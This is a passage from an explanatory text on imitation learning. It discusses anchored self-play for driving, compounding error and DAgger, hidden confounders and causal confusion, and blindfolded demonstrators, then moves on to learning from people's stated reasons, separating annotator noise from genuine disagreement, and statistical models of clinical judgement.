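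All three experts chose one of the two Diplodocus versions as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed on which. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". Experts can disagree this much about the quality of play even in a game with an exact score, though here the researchers could at least check their opinions against the results.

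### Half an hour of human driving

Driving resembles Diplomacy in that each driver has a destination but also needs the others to behave predictably. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied the anchor to driving, using a policy cloned from 30 minutes of recorded driving. Faster simulators have since allowed much larger tests.

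Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, scored their program plus one for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or leaving the road. It practised in simulation for the equivalent of about 63 years, with the same policy controlling every road user. The researchers then put it into 10,000 recorded traffic scenes it had not seen in training, where the other road users repeated what real people had done.

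Without human data, the program caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes. With an anchor cloned from 30 minutes of driving, it caused one in 0.7 per cent. More human data made little difference, with 0.6 per cent for three hours and 0.8 for 30 hours. A leading imitation program caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes after learning from 52 days of driving, and in 12.5 per cent when it had only the same half hour. (The anchor did have a cost, since the program with the 30-minute anchor left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.6 per cent without an anchor.)

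The anchor also changed how the program drove. The unanchored program finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average and the anchored one in 6.4, because the usual training method favours reaching a goal as soon as possible. People do not drive that way. The anchored program kept longer gaps and gave way more at junctions. Its collisions were milder, with 2 per cent above the severity at which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with 23 per cent for the unanchored program.

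Cornelisse and colleagues reverse the penalty and use KL(τ‖π), which averages over the actions people would choose. This penalty is large mainly when a program rarely does something that people often do. In the example with two conventions, at λ = 0.01, the program would still follow A about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.04 per cent under the Diplomacy version.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Diplomacy version and uses a large imitation model as the anchor. The researchers measured realism by how closely the simulated traffic matched recorded human traffic. Plain self-play scored 0.710, anchored self-play 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. The quality of the anchor mattered little, since a program trained with a small anchor that scored 0.636 still reached 0.732. Chang and colleagues conclude that the anchor works as a loose guide rather than a target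 to copy.

Realism is not the same as driving well, though. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park while their program continued straight along the road. The program received a lower realism score because it didn't do what that driver had done. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the imitation program was the most realistic, scoring 0.755 against 0.725 for anchored self-play, but it also caused more than twice as many collisions.

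The replayed scenes are a weaker test of conventions than the Diplomacy tournament, because a recorded driver cannot wave the program through or brake when it pulls out. Programs that the researchers trained directly against recordings did even better in this test, causing collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes, but they collided with one another more often than the anchored programs did. None of these programs has yet been tested at a junction with a live driver.

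### Self-play driving without human data

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a program can do without an anchor. Its program, GIGAFLOW, practised for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without ever seeing human driving, and it beat the best specialised programs on three standard driving tests. In one test, it was involved in 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes based on real traffic, and the researchers judged only five of the collisions to be both avoidable and its fault. It learned to merge in turn and manage crowded roundabouts, and its realism score of 0.62 was higher than those of several programs trained on human data.

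This shows that training without human data can produce conduct that fits in with people's. But GIGAFLOW's score already included many human conventions. Besides reaching goals and avoiding collisions, it rewarded staying centred in the lane and aligned with it, and it penalised running red lights and stop signs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this score minimal, while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned terms in it and regard the tuning as the laborious part.

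GIGAFLOW also gave each simulated driver different weights for these terms, so some were cautious and a few would drive against the traffic. Since a driver could not see the others' weights, it had to cope with many driving styles. This probably kept it from relying on one private convention, which DORA had done. *SHRED* (2026) similarly trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without demonstrations or an anchor, and gives each type its own rewards.

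Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show what happens to conventions that the score leaves out. They trained a similar but much smaller program on a map of Tartu in Estonia, then tested it one traffic rule at a time. In 127 of 128 cases, a car that started in the wrong lane for a turn moved to the correct lane before turning. The map may have helped, since it links lanes only where cars may legally move between them, and the program earned rewards for following routes along those links.

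The program did much worse at giving way. The researchers set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road marked with a yield line. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of the meetings the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. Hiding the line from the program changed its behaviour in only one meeting. The same policy controlled both cars, and they avoided each other reliably without following the rule people use. In another simulator, where other software drove the surrounding cars, two of the program's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop.

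The program stopped for pedestrians waiting at a crossing in only 39 per cent of cases. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove past in front of them in 15 per cent. The researchers' scoring system penalised the program for running a red light only if the car crossed a line drawn across its own lane, so the program sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

GIGAFLOW's better results suggest that a larger network or longer training might fix some of this. The red-light penalty is also easy to fix. But Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general procedure for deciding whether a car has yielded, and without one they cannot reward yielding. They suggest adding human data for such cases, which could help because a driver can demonstrate yielding without being able to define it.

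### An anchor without a score

In both Diplomacy and driving, programs used human data to learn conventions that the score did not specify, and training on the score gave them an incentive to do better than the people they copied. Chang and colleagues found that anchoring can replace a small part of the score. Once they had anchored their program to human driving, they could drop the reward for reaching a destination without losing realism, but they kept the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

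Now suppose the park office clones an anchor policy, τ, from its file of past requests, and τ gives "allow" a probability of 0.7 for a certain kind of scooter request. The office has no score from which to calculate Q values, which amounts to giving both answers the same Q. The factor exp(Q/λ) then cancels out, so π equals τ whatever the value of λ. The program allows 70 per cent of such requests, just as a plain behaviour clone would.

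The office could use a crude score, such as the number of complaints, and rely on the anchor to prevent the worst results. It would then have to choose λ, which sets how many complaints must be avoided to justify departing from what wardens usually do. Bakhtin and colleagues could compare values of λ by playing more games, which the office cannot do.

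## What a record of decisions leaves out: unvisited situations, hidden information and reasons

Besides having no score, the park office's file covers only the situations the warden met and the facts somebody wrote down, and it records her decisions without her reasons. A program can copy those decisions faithfully and still decide badly when a case depends on something the file leaves out.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

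A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so a recording of her driving seldom shows how to get back from the verge. A policy trained to imitate her will make errors and eventually drift towards the verge. It then has few or no examples to follow, so its next action is likely to be worse, a problem researchers call compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert meets, the copy chooses a different action with probability ε. In the worst case, its first wrong action takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong too. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is at most tε, so the expected extra cost at that step is also at most tε. Adding up the steps gives

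ε + 2ε + … + Tε = ε · T(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

(If the errors fall mostly in the early steps, the total can exceed the middle expression, but never T²ε.)

If a copy has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, and errors are independent, it completes a 100-step task without error in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of runs. In the other 63 per cent, it departs from the expert's path. A copy that never recovers spends an average of about 37 steps per run off the path, while one that recovers at once averages one mistake per run. The quadratic growth is easy to see at much lower error rates. At 0.01 per cent, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected number of steps off the path from about 0.5 to 2 for a copy that never recovers.

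Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that some tasks do produce quadratic growth.

The park office avoids this problem as long as each request is independent of earlier decisions, because then T is 1. The risk is greater if decisions change the park. If the program wrongly lets a wedding van onto the lawn, the ruts make the next van look harmless, and soon the program is answering requests about a churned-up field. The file contains no such requests, because the warden never let the lawn get into that state.

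### Asking the expert about the copy's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), keeps the expert available during training:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy performs the task, and its mistakes take it into situations that the expert would have avoided.
3. The expert says what she would have done in each of them.
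4. The program adds her answers to the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, it keeps the policy that does best in a final check.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a process in which the expert, in effect, keeps saying whether she agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done.

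The bound for this method uses a different error rate. Let ε now be the chance that the copy disagrees with the expert in the situations that the copy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a run in which the copy handles the first few steps and the expert handles the rest. Giving the copy one more step changes the result only if it would choose differently there, which happens with probability ε, and the change costs at most u. It takes T such handovers to get from a run handled entirely by the expert to one handled entirely by the copy, so the total extra cost is at most

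uTε

If a mistake takes at most five steps to correct, u is 5. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, the bound is then 5 steps, compared with the 37 lost by the copy that never recovered. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than the old one. The error rate must also be achievable, which means that some policy available to the program has to match the expert's choices across all the odd situations that the earlier policies got into.

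Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A person demonstrated the steering on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Ordinary cloning did not improve as the person recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed nothing about recovering from a mistake. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually replaces the expert with a mixture of learned policies, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each of which added one lap of data, the kart never fell off.

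In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of how to get free. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but in later rounds they learned from the expert's corrections. The best of them travelled an average of 3,030 units in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

DAgger helps much less when a program's mistakes hardly affect its next input. In a test on reading handwritten words letter by letter, the program used its guess at the previous letter to help identify the next one. Ordinary training on correct previous letters gave 83.6 per cent accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5 per cent.

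The expert in these games could easily say what to do from a bad position, but the park warden might find it harder to say whether a fifth van may cross a lawn that four vans have already ruined. She would have refused the first van, so she may have no settled view about the fifth.

### Why longer tasks need not mean larger errors

Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic about copying long tasks without an expert on hand. Their bound for single decisions, given earlier for the park, also holds for whole runs, where n is the number of complete recorded runs and R is the range of a run's total score. The number of steps does not appear in the bound. Under the assumptions used for the park's 10,000 decisions, 10,000 runs would limit the shortfall to the same 0.014, whether each run has 10 steps or 1,000.

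Their proof considers the chance that the copy and the expert ever disagree during a run, which was 63 per cent in the earlier example. The copy loses nothing if they never disagree and at most R if they do, so the shortfall is at most R times that chance. The two runs are the same until the first disagreement, so the chance can be worked out from the expert's runs alone, without considering unfamiliar situations. The behaviour-cloning loss adds up a logarithm for every step of every run, and minimising it reduces the chance of any disagreement over a whole run roughly in proportion to 1/n.

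This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell's result. A copy with a fixed error rate of 1 per cent per step will still make at least one error in 63 per cent of 100-step runs. But the error rate can fall as tasks get longer, because a longer run also contains more decisions to learn from.

That argument only works if the copy uses one rule throughout the run. If it has to learn a separate rule for each step, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies grows in proportion to T, and the dependence on length returns. The dependence is linear if the total score has a fixed range and quadratic if every step can earn a point. Consulting the expert can help when the rules are separate. With a shared rule, Foster and colleagues prove that no method improves on their bound in every case, even one that consults the expert during training. They add that nearly all practical work uses shared rules.

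The researchers also tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and on BeamRider, an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. As they lengthened the task, the gap between the copy's performance and the expert's did not grow on the walker and shrank slightly in BeamRider.

The guarantee is weaker when the expert does not always give the same answer in the same situation. In the worst case, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs instead of twice as many.

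The condition least likely to hold in practice is that the candidate policies include the expert's own. The clone that played Mario did not meet it, because the expert planner had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly, while the clone had only features of the screen image and a simple linear rule for each button. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches may explain why engineers so often find it useful to keep consulting the expert.

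### Copying actions that are numbers

Counting disagreements makes sense when the action is "allow" or "refuse", but not when it is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. A copy that should turn the wheel by 12 degrees may turn it by 12.01, so it disagrees with the expert at practically every step. It matters more whether these small differences shrink or grow. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that guarantees like Foster's require a kind of closeness to the expert that a copy cannot achieve when actions are continuous.

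Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the differences can grow exponentially. If an error starts at a hundredth of a millimetre and grows by 10% at each step, it reaches about 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

The result holds even for stable systems, in which a disturbance dies away if nobody interferes. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps her own world stable, but her policy would destabilise the other. The recordings are not enough to show which world the copy is in. Doing nothing would keep either world stable, but it would not imitate the expert. Any policy the copy learns therefore either imitates the expert badly or makes one of the worlds unstable.

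This applies to any method that learns only from expert recordings, if the result is a smooth policy that chooses each action from the current situation alone, with at most some noise that is the same everywhere. Engineers can avoid the problem with more complicated policies. One common technique is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the situation in between. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations also solve the problem, even for plain behaviour cloning. But if the system is unstable, the worst-case error remains exponential for every method that learns only from recordings.

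When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their hard systems, plain cloning accumulated large errors, and using chunks of four or eight actions reduced them. Sending no control signal, or random ones, produced larger errors at first but smaller errors than every learned policy by the end.

These systems were designed to be difficult. Foster's simulated walker also has continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the length of the task. The theorem therefore shows makers of robots and cars what could happen, but not that it usually does. It matters less for a warden or a licensing officer, who normally chooses between a few distinct answers.

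### New mazes

A copy may also face a task that the expert never performed. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) tested this in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, using mazes on five-by-five grids. The program saw an image of the entire maze and had to get from the bottom left to the top right. They trained it on shortest paths through one set of mazes and tested it on others with different walls.

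| Method | Training mazes solved | New mazes solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 37% | 2% |
| DAgger | 57% | 4% |
| Behaviour cloning, ten times the training | 100% | 34% |
| Behaviour cloning, stronger network | 100% | 53% |

DAgger could consult the expert only in the training mazes. It learned to recover from more of its mistakes there, but this hardly helped in new mazes. The stronger network helped much more, so the poor results in the first row are partly due to a weak network. But a program that solves every maze it has trained on and about half of the new ones has probably not learned to find a path. Gavenski and Rodrigues think it has learned to associate patterns of walls with particular moves.

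They also found that common tests of imitation learning can hide this weakness. In MountainCar, a program has to rock a car back and forth until it can climb a hill, and an average score of −110 counts as success. The researchers recorded one sequence of actions and replayed it blindly from 100 different starting positions, and it averaged −104.87, which is good enough to pass.

### Facts that the expert saw and the record lacks

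Collecting more cases cannot make up for a fact that nobody recorded. Suppose a judge is lenient to 80 per cent of defendants who show visible remorse and to 20 per cent of those who do not. Half the defendants show it, so she is lenient in half of her cases. The record omits remorse, and the cases look alike on paper.

A copy trained on this record gives leniency a probability of 0.5. Its overall rate matches the judge's exactly, but it agrees with her in only half of the individual cases, which is no better than tossing a coin. More cases would not help, because they would all lack the same fact. If the record did include remorse, a copy that always chose the judge's more usual answer would agree with her 80 per cent of the time. (A copy that drew its answers at random, using her probabilities, would agree 68 per cent of the time.)

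Someone who checked only the overall rate would not notice that a remorseful defendant's chance of leniency has dropped from 80 to 50 per cent, while an unrepentant one's has risen from 20 to 50.

In practice, a record usually contains something correlated with the missing fact. Suppose 80 per cent of remorseful defendants plead guilty, and 30 per cent of the others do. The judge ignores the plea itself, but she is still lenient in 64 per cent of cases with a guilty plea and 33 per cent of cases without one, and the copy will learn these rates. If it always picks the more likely decision, it now agrees with her 65 per cent of the time.

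Now suppose lawyers start advising every client to plead guilty. The judge still decides as before and is lenient in half of her cases. The copy becomes lenient in all of them, and the agreement of its decisions with hers falls back to 50 per cent. The plea is no longer a useful clue because defendants no longer choose it for the old reasons.

### When copying works despite a hidden fact

A copy can miss something that influenced the expert and still do equally well, but it can do worse if the missing information affects which choice is better. Suppose remorseful defendants seldom reoffend, so leniency is better for them and severity is better for everyone else. If the better choice scores 1 and the worse one 0, the judge averages 0.8 and the copy that has no information about remorse averages 0.5.

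Suppose instead that remorse influences the judge's decisions but is unrelated to what happens later. Leniency scores 0.6 and severity 0.4 for every defendant. The judge and the copy now both average 0.5. The copy still disagrees with her in half of the cases, but the disagreements don't lower its average score.

The hidden fact does harm in the first example because it affects both the decision and, separately, the result. Researchers in causal inference draw such relationships as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses these diagrams to give a complete condition for when behaviour cloning can match an expert's performance.

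For a single decision, copying is safe if the facts available to the copy block every route in the diagram that links the decision to the result through a common cause. For example, the judge might never see the defendant and might learn about remorse only from a probation officer's report. If the report is in the file, the copy can respond to it exactly as the judge does. Remorse still affects reoffending, but once the report is known, knowing about the remorse itself doesn't help predict the judge's decision.

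The condition is attractive for loosely specified work because nobody has to write down the score. But someone has to draw the diagram, which requires knowing what influenced the expert and what influences a good result. This is harder when standards are disputed. For example, a councillor who cares only about injuries and one who cares about fairness between applicants will disagree about which hidden facts matter.

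### Cues that come from the decision itself

Adding facts to the record can also make a copy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In a recording, the light is an excellent predictor of braking a moment later, so the copy may learn to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the copy doesn't brake.

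If someone covered the light, the copy would have to rely on the road. It might predict the recorded actions slightly less well, but it would drive better. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in video games. When they added the player's previous action to the image, the copies predicted the recorded actions better but played worse.

Bareinboim and colleagues' distinction between seeing and doing helps to explain the mistake. Seeing the light on is good evidence that the car is slowing down, but switching the light on would not slow the car. A recording contains only observations made while the expert was in control.

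The same thing could happen in the park office. Suppose a clerk attaches an appeal form to a request whenever he hears that the warden will refuse it. A program trained on the scanned files could predict her refusals almost perfectly from the form. New requests arrive without one, so the program would allow nearly all of them. Testing it on old files would not reveal the problem, because those files include the forms too.

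To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a policy that could work with any selection of the available cues. They then chose among the selections either by asking the expert about a few situations or by letting the policy act and measuring its score. The office could use the first method by asking the warden, but it can't use the second because it has no score to measure.

### Hiding information from the expert

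In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the situation from the demonstrator but left it in the copy's training data. This is almost the opposite of the obvious remedy for a fact hidden from the copy, which is to record it.

The main task was to push a peg into a hole of the same shape with a robot arm. A person steered the arm while watching images from cameras on its wrist. A demonstrator who can see the hole lines up the peg and pushes it in, so the recording shows the right movement for that shape but very little searching. When the hole was masked out of the image, the demonstrator had to try different angles until the peg went in. On one shape, masking increased the average length of a demonstration from about 69 steps to 166. The recordings kept the unmasked images, so the two copies had the same kind of data and differed only in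 the behaviour they imitated.

The table shows results after training on two shapes, a square and a star. In some versions the researchers added random noise to the demonstrator's view instead of masking the hole.

| Demonstrator's view | Demonstrator succeeded | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full image | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Some noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
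| More noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Most noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Masking the hole raised success on the new shapes from 20 and 17 per cent to 100 and 96 per cent. It also helped on the familiar shapes, probably because lighting and small control errors vary even there, and a model that has learned to search can correct for them. When there was too much noise, the demonstrators struggled, and the models trained on their demonstrations did badly.

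The researchers found a similar effect in two video games. In one, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the blindfolded players could see only the area around the mouse. Their runs averaged 52 steps, compared with 29 for players who saw everything. To check whether the extra steps alone explained the benefit, the researchers gave the copy trained on players who saw everything more than twice as many runs, so that both copies learned from the same number of steps. That copy still did poorly on new mazes.

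Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on the copy's shortfall. The part that concerns new tasks grows in proportion to

√(I/m)

where m is the number of tasks demonstrated and I measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour draws on information about the particular task. Halving I therefore does as much for this part of the bound as demonstrating twice as many tasks. The bound has another term for any mistakes that the demonstrator makes because of the blindfold, so hiding information only pays if she can still do the task well.

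In the park, this suggests recording how the warden finds things out. If she already knows that an applicant's van is heavy, she refuses at once, and the copy learns little that it could use for a stranger's van. A warden who didn't know would ask for the weight, and a copy could learn to ask too. The analogy is limited because nobody disputes whether a peg is in its hole, and a demonstrator can keep trying until it is. If the judge decided cases without seeing the defendants, a copy could follow her more closely, but only because she had given up information that may have improved her decisions.

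### Decisions that fit several reasons

Even a record that contains every relevant fact may not show why those facts mattered. Suppose a warden has refused motorbikes, diesel vans and petrol quad bikes, and has allowed prams, pushed wheelchairs and children's tricycles. She might be trying to keep out noise, or things that could injure a walker, or anything with a motor. Each reason fits every decision on file, but they can give different answers in new cases.

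| New request | Keep out noise | Keep out danger | Keep out motors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast racing bicycle | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Silent electric van | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Slow powered wheelchair | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

Collecting more requests of the old kinds would not help, no matter how many. If she follows only one of the three reasons, her decisions on the racing bicycle and the wheelchair would show which one.

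Real files leave far more possibilities open. If each request has ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible kinds of request. A file that covers 100 of them leaves 924 undecided, so 2⁹²⁴ different rules fit it perfectly. Most of these rules are absurd, and a trained network will not learn one at random. But since they all fit the file equally well, which one it learns depends on the design of the network and its training, or on other data.

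The maze experiment may be an example, because a program that turns right beside a certain pattern of walls and one that turns right because the path leads there behave identically in the training mazes. In *Beyond Mimicry*, a position paper without new experiments, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) argue that current imitation methods generally learn associations like the one with the walls, and so fail when the context changes. They propose measuring how far a new situation can differ from the training examples before the success rate drops below a chosen level. In the park example, someone could change one feature of a request at a time, such as the motor or the noise, and see which change reverses the program's answer.

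### Why conduct does not separate values from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is a different approach to imitation that tries to recover the expert's aim. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe it as a way to learn why an expert acts, whereas ordinary imitation learns how. The method tries to find a score that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a new policy to maximise it. If the score is right, the new policy may cope with changed conditions and may even outperform the expert.

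Armstrong and Mindermann identified a basic obstacle in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). People act on their values, but they also make mistakes, so conduct depends on both:

conduct = planner(values)

Here, "planner" means whatever turns a person's values into actions, including her habits and errors. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both the values and the planner.

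Suppose the warden refuses every scooter request that she reads late on a Friday. She may want quiet weekends, or she may have nothing against scooters but be tired by then and refuse whatever she reads. Both explanations predict the same refusals every future Friday.

More data can resolve the ambiguity between noise and danger, because those reasons give different answers to some requests. It cannot resolve this one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a complete account of what someone would do in every possible situation fits many combinations of planner and values. They include some extreme ones:

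- The warden is perfectly rational, and all she values is acting exactly as she does.
- She has the opposite values and always makes the choice that is worst by her own standards.
- She values nothing, and her decisions are pure habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner cannot rule out these explanations, however silly they seem, by preferring simpler ones. To describe the first combination, one need only describe the warden's conduct and add that she values it. A description of her real values and real weaknesses must also be enough to work out her conduct, so it cannot be much shorter and is probably longer. The same reasoning applies to reversing her values and her planner together, because this adds only a few words to any description.

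People routinely distinguish each other's mistakes from their values because they already assume, for example, that tired people decide badly or that regret is a sign of a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner also needs such assumptions and cannot get them from conduct alone. If the warden says on Monday that she was too tired to think, her remark is useful evidence only to someone who already assumes that such remarks are usually sincere and accurate.

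A behaviour clone avoids the problem because it copies the expert's conduct without separating mistakes from preferences. The problem returns when someone wants the program to leave out the expert's mistakes. Most people would accept the assumption needed to treat the effects of Friday tiredness as mistakes. The admissions panel at St George's is a harder case, because its gradings alone could not show whether the members believed in equal treatment and failed to live up to it, or preferred white men. The Commission for Racial Equality did not need to know which was true, because it could apply a standard from outside the panel.

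### Training on reasons as well as decisions

The park office could ask the warden to write down her reason each time. A note on the quad-bike request saying "too noisy" is evidence for the first column of the table and against the other two. The program could then learn to produce the reason before the decision, with the loss

−log π(reason | situation) − log π(decision | situation, reason)

The first term rewards the program for predicting what she wrote, and the second for predicting what she decided in the light of it.

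*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) tested whether a program learns better from a demonstrator's intentions and actions together than from actions alone. The program had to follow written instructions in a simulated world of rooms, doors and objects. Ordinary behaviour cloning learned only from the demonstrator's actions. Thought cloning also learned from a sentence at each stage describing what the demonstrator was trying to do. It then produced its own sentences, which helped it choose its actions. Thought cloning learned faster than behaviour cloning, and its advantage grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks.

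Hsieh and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023). They trained small models to answer questions, using either the answers alone or the answers with written explanations generated by a model with 540 billion parameters. On one set of questions, a model with 770 million parameters outperformed the large model after training with explanations on 80 per cent of the available data. Without explanations, the same small model struggled to match the large one even after training on all the data.

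Both experiments suggest that a model can learn more from decisions accompanied by reasons than from the same decisions alone, but the reasons they used were unusually good. In Hu and Clune's experiment, software generated the sentences from the demonstrator's actual plan, so they were guaranteed to be accurate. The questions in Hsieh's experiment had correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the explanations helped.

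A warden's notes might be less reliable. She may write "too noisy" because it is quick and nobody will object, when she actually refused because the last quad-bike rider was rude to her. The St George's panel is unlikely to have written "foreign surname" as a reason on an application. A program trained on such notes would learn to give acceptable reasons for decisions it had learned to make on other grounds. The office could test for this by changing the stated reason but not the request. If the program still refuses the quad bike after someone replaces "too noisy" with "quiet enough", it is probably not using the reason.

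Even honest notes would leave some cases open. If a warden writes "too noisy" about quad bikes and "needed for access" about powered wheelchairs, her notes don't show what she would do about a noisy wheelchair. To decide that case, the program would need information on how much noise counts against access.

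## Copying people who disagree

So far the park has had one warden. If it has several, similar requests may get different answers for two reasons. One is noise, as when a warden who is tired or skimmed the form refuses a scooter she would have allowed on another day. The other is dispute, where each warden answers consistently but they hold different standards. A copy can decide better than the wardens it learned from if it leaves out the noise, but if it leaves out one side of a dispute, it takes the other side.

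### Telling noise from dispute

Suppose two parks have each allowed 60 per cent of a certain kind of scooter request. In one, a single warden handles every request and decides inconsistently. In the other, some wardens always allow such requests and the rest always refuse, and the wardens who always allow them happened to handle 60 per cent of the requests. If the files leave out who decided, the two parks' files look the same, and behaviour cloning gives "allow" a probability of 0.6 in both.

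The offices could find out more by giving their wardens the same request twice, a few weeks apart. The wavering warden would repeat her answer only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while every warden in the other park would repeat hers. This test needs repeated requests and the name of the warden who decided each one, and an ordinary file may have neither.

Most real disagreement is probably a mixture of noise and differences in judgement. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of toxicity ratings for online comments. On average, more than a third of raters disagreed with any given "toxic" label, even after the analysis adjusted for noise.

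### What a vote removes

Where a right answer exists, a majority vote can correct individual mistakes. Suppose three wardens are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 0.7³, or 34.3 per cent, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1 per cent. The majority is therefore right in 78.4 per cent of cases. With eleven such wardens, it would be right in about 92 per cent.

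Majority voting does not correct a bias that all the wardens share. Suppose they all get the same fifth of cases wrong because they share a false belief, such as that electric scooters are as loud as motorbikes. To be right 70 per cent of the time overall, each warden must be right in 87.5 per cent of the other cases. A majority of three is then right 76.6 per cent of the time, and adding more wardens cannot raise that above 80 per cent. If each warden is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three does worse than a single warden and is right in just 35 per cent of cases.

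### Models that outperform the clinicians they copy

A statistician can also average out the noise in one person's judgements, even if that person never judges the same case twice. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) did this for 29 clinical psychologists. Each had judged how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on their scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted each psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. This is close to behaviour cloning with a very simple policy.

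He then found that the typical psychologist's judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, while the typical model's had 0.31. The gain is small but consistent, since 86 per cent of the psychologists were less accurate than their own models. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

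He also gives an equation for the model's advantage over the person:

G · Rₑ · (1 − Rₛ) − C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's judgements, and G measures how closely those two sums agree. C measures how closely the psychologist's departures from her own weighted sum match the errors of the best sum. The term before the minus sign is the accuracy she loses by not sticking to her own weights, and the term after it is the accuracy she gains from insight that no weighted sum can express, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination. For the typical psychologist these terms were about 0.07 and 0.05, so she lost slightly more accuracy through inconsistency than she gained through such insight.

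Averaging all 29 psychologists' judgements worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A model of that average did no better (0.33), because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Neither averaging nor modelling removes a misconception that the judges share, as Goldberg notes, quoting an earlier warning from Cronbach and Gleser. A model of the St George's admissions panel, for example, would have penalised applicants with foreign surnames more consistently than the panel did.

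*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of whether these models distil an expert's policy and discard the noise. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan built some models with random weights, making sure only that each score counted in the right direction, and others that weighted every score equally. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome in five data sets.

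| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later staff ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that a formula gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

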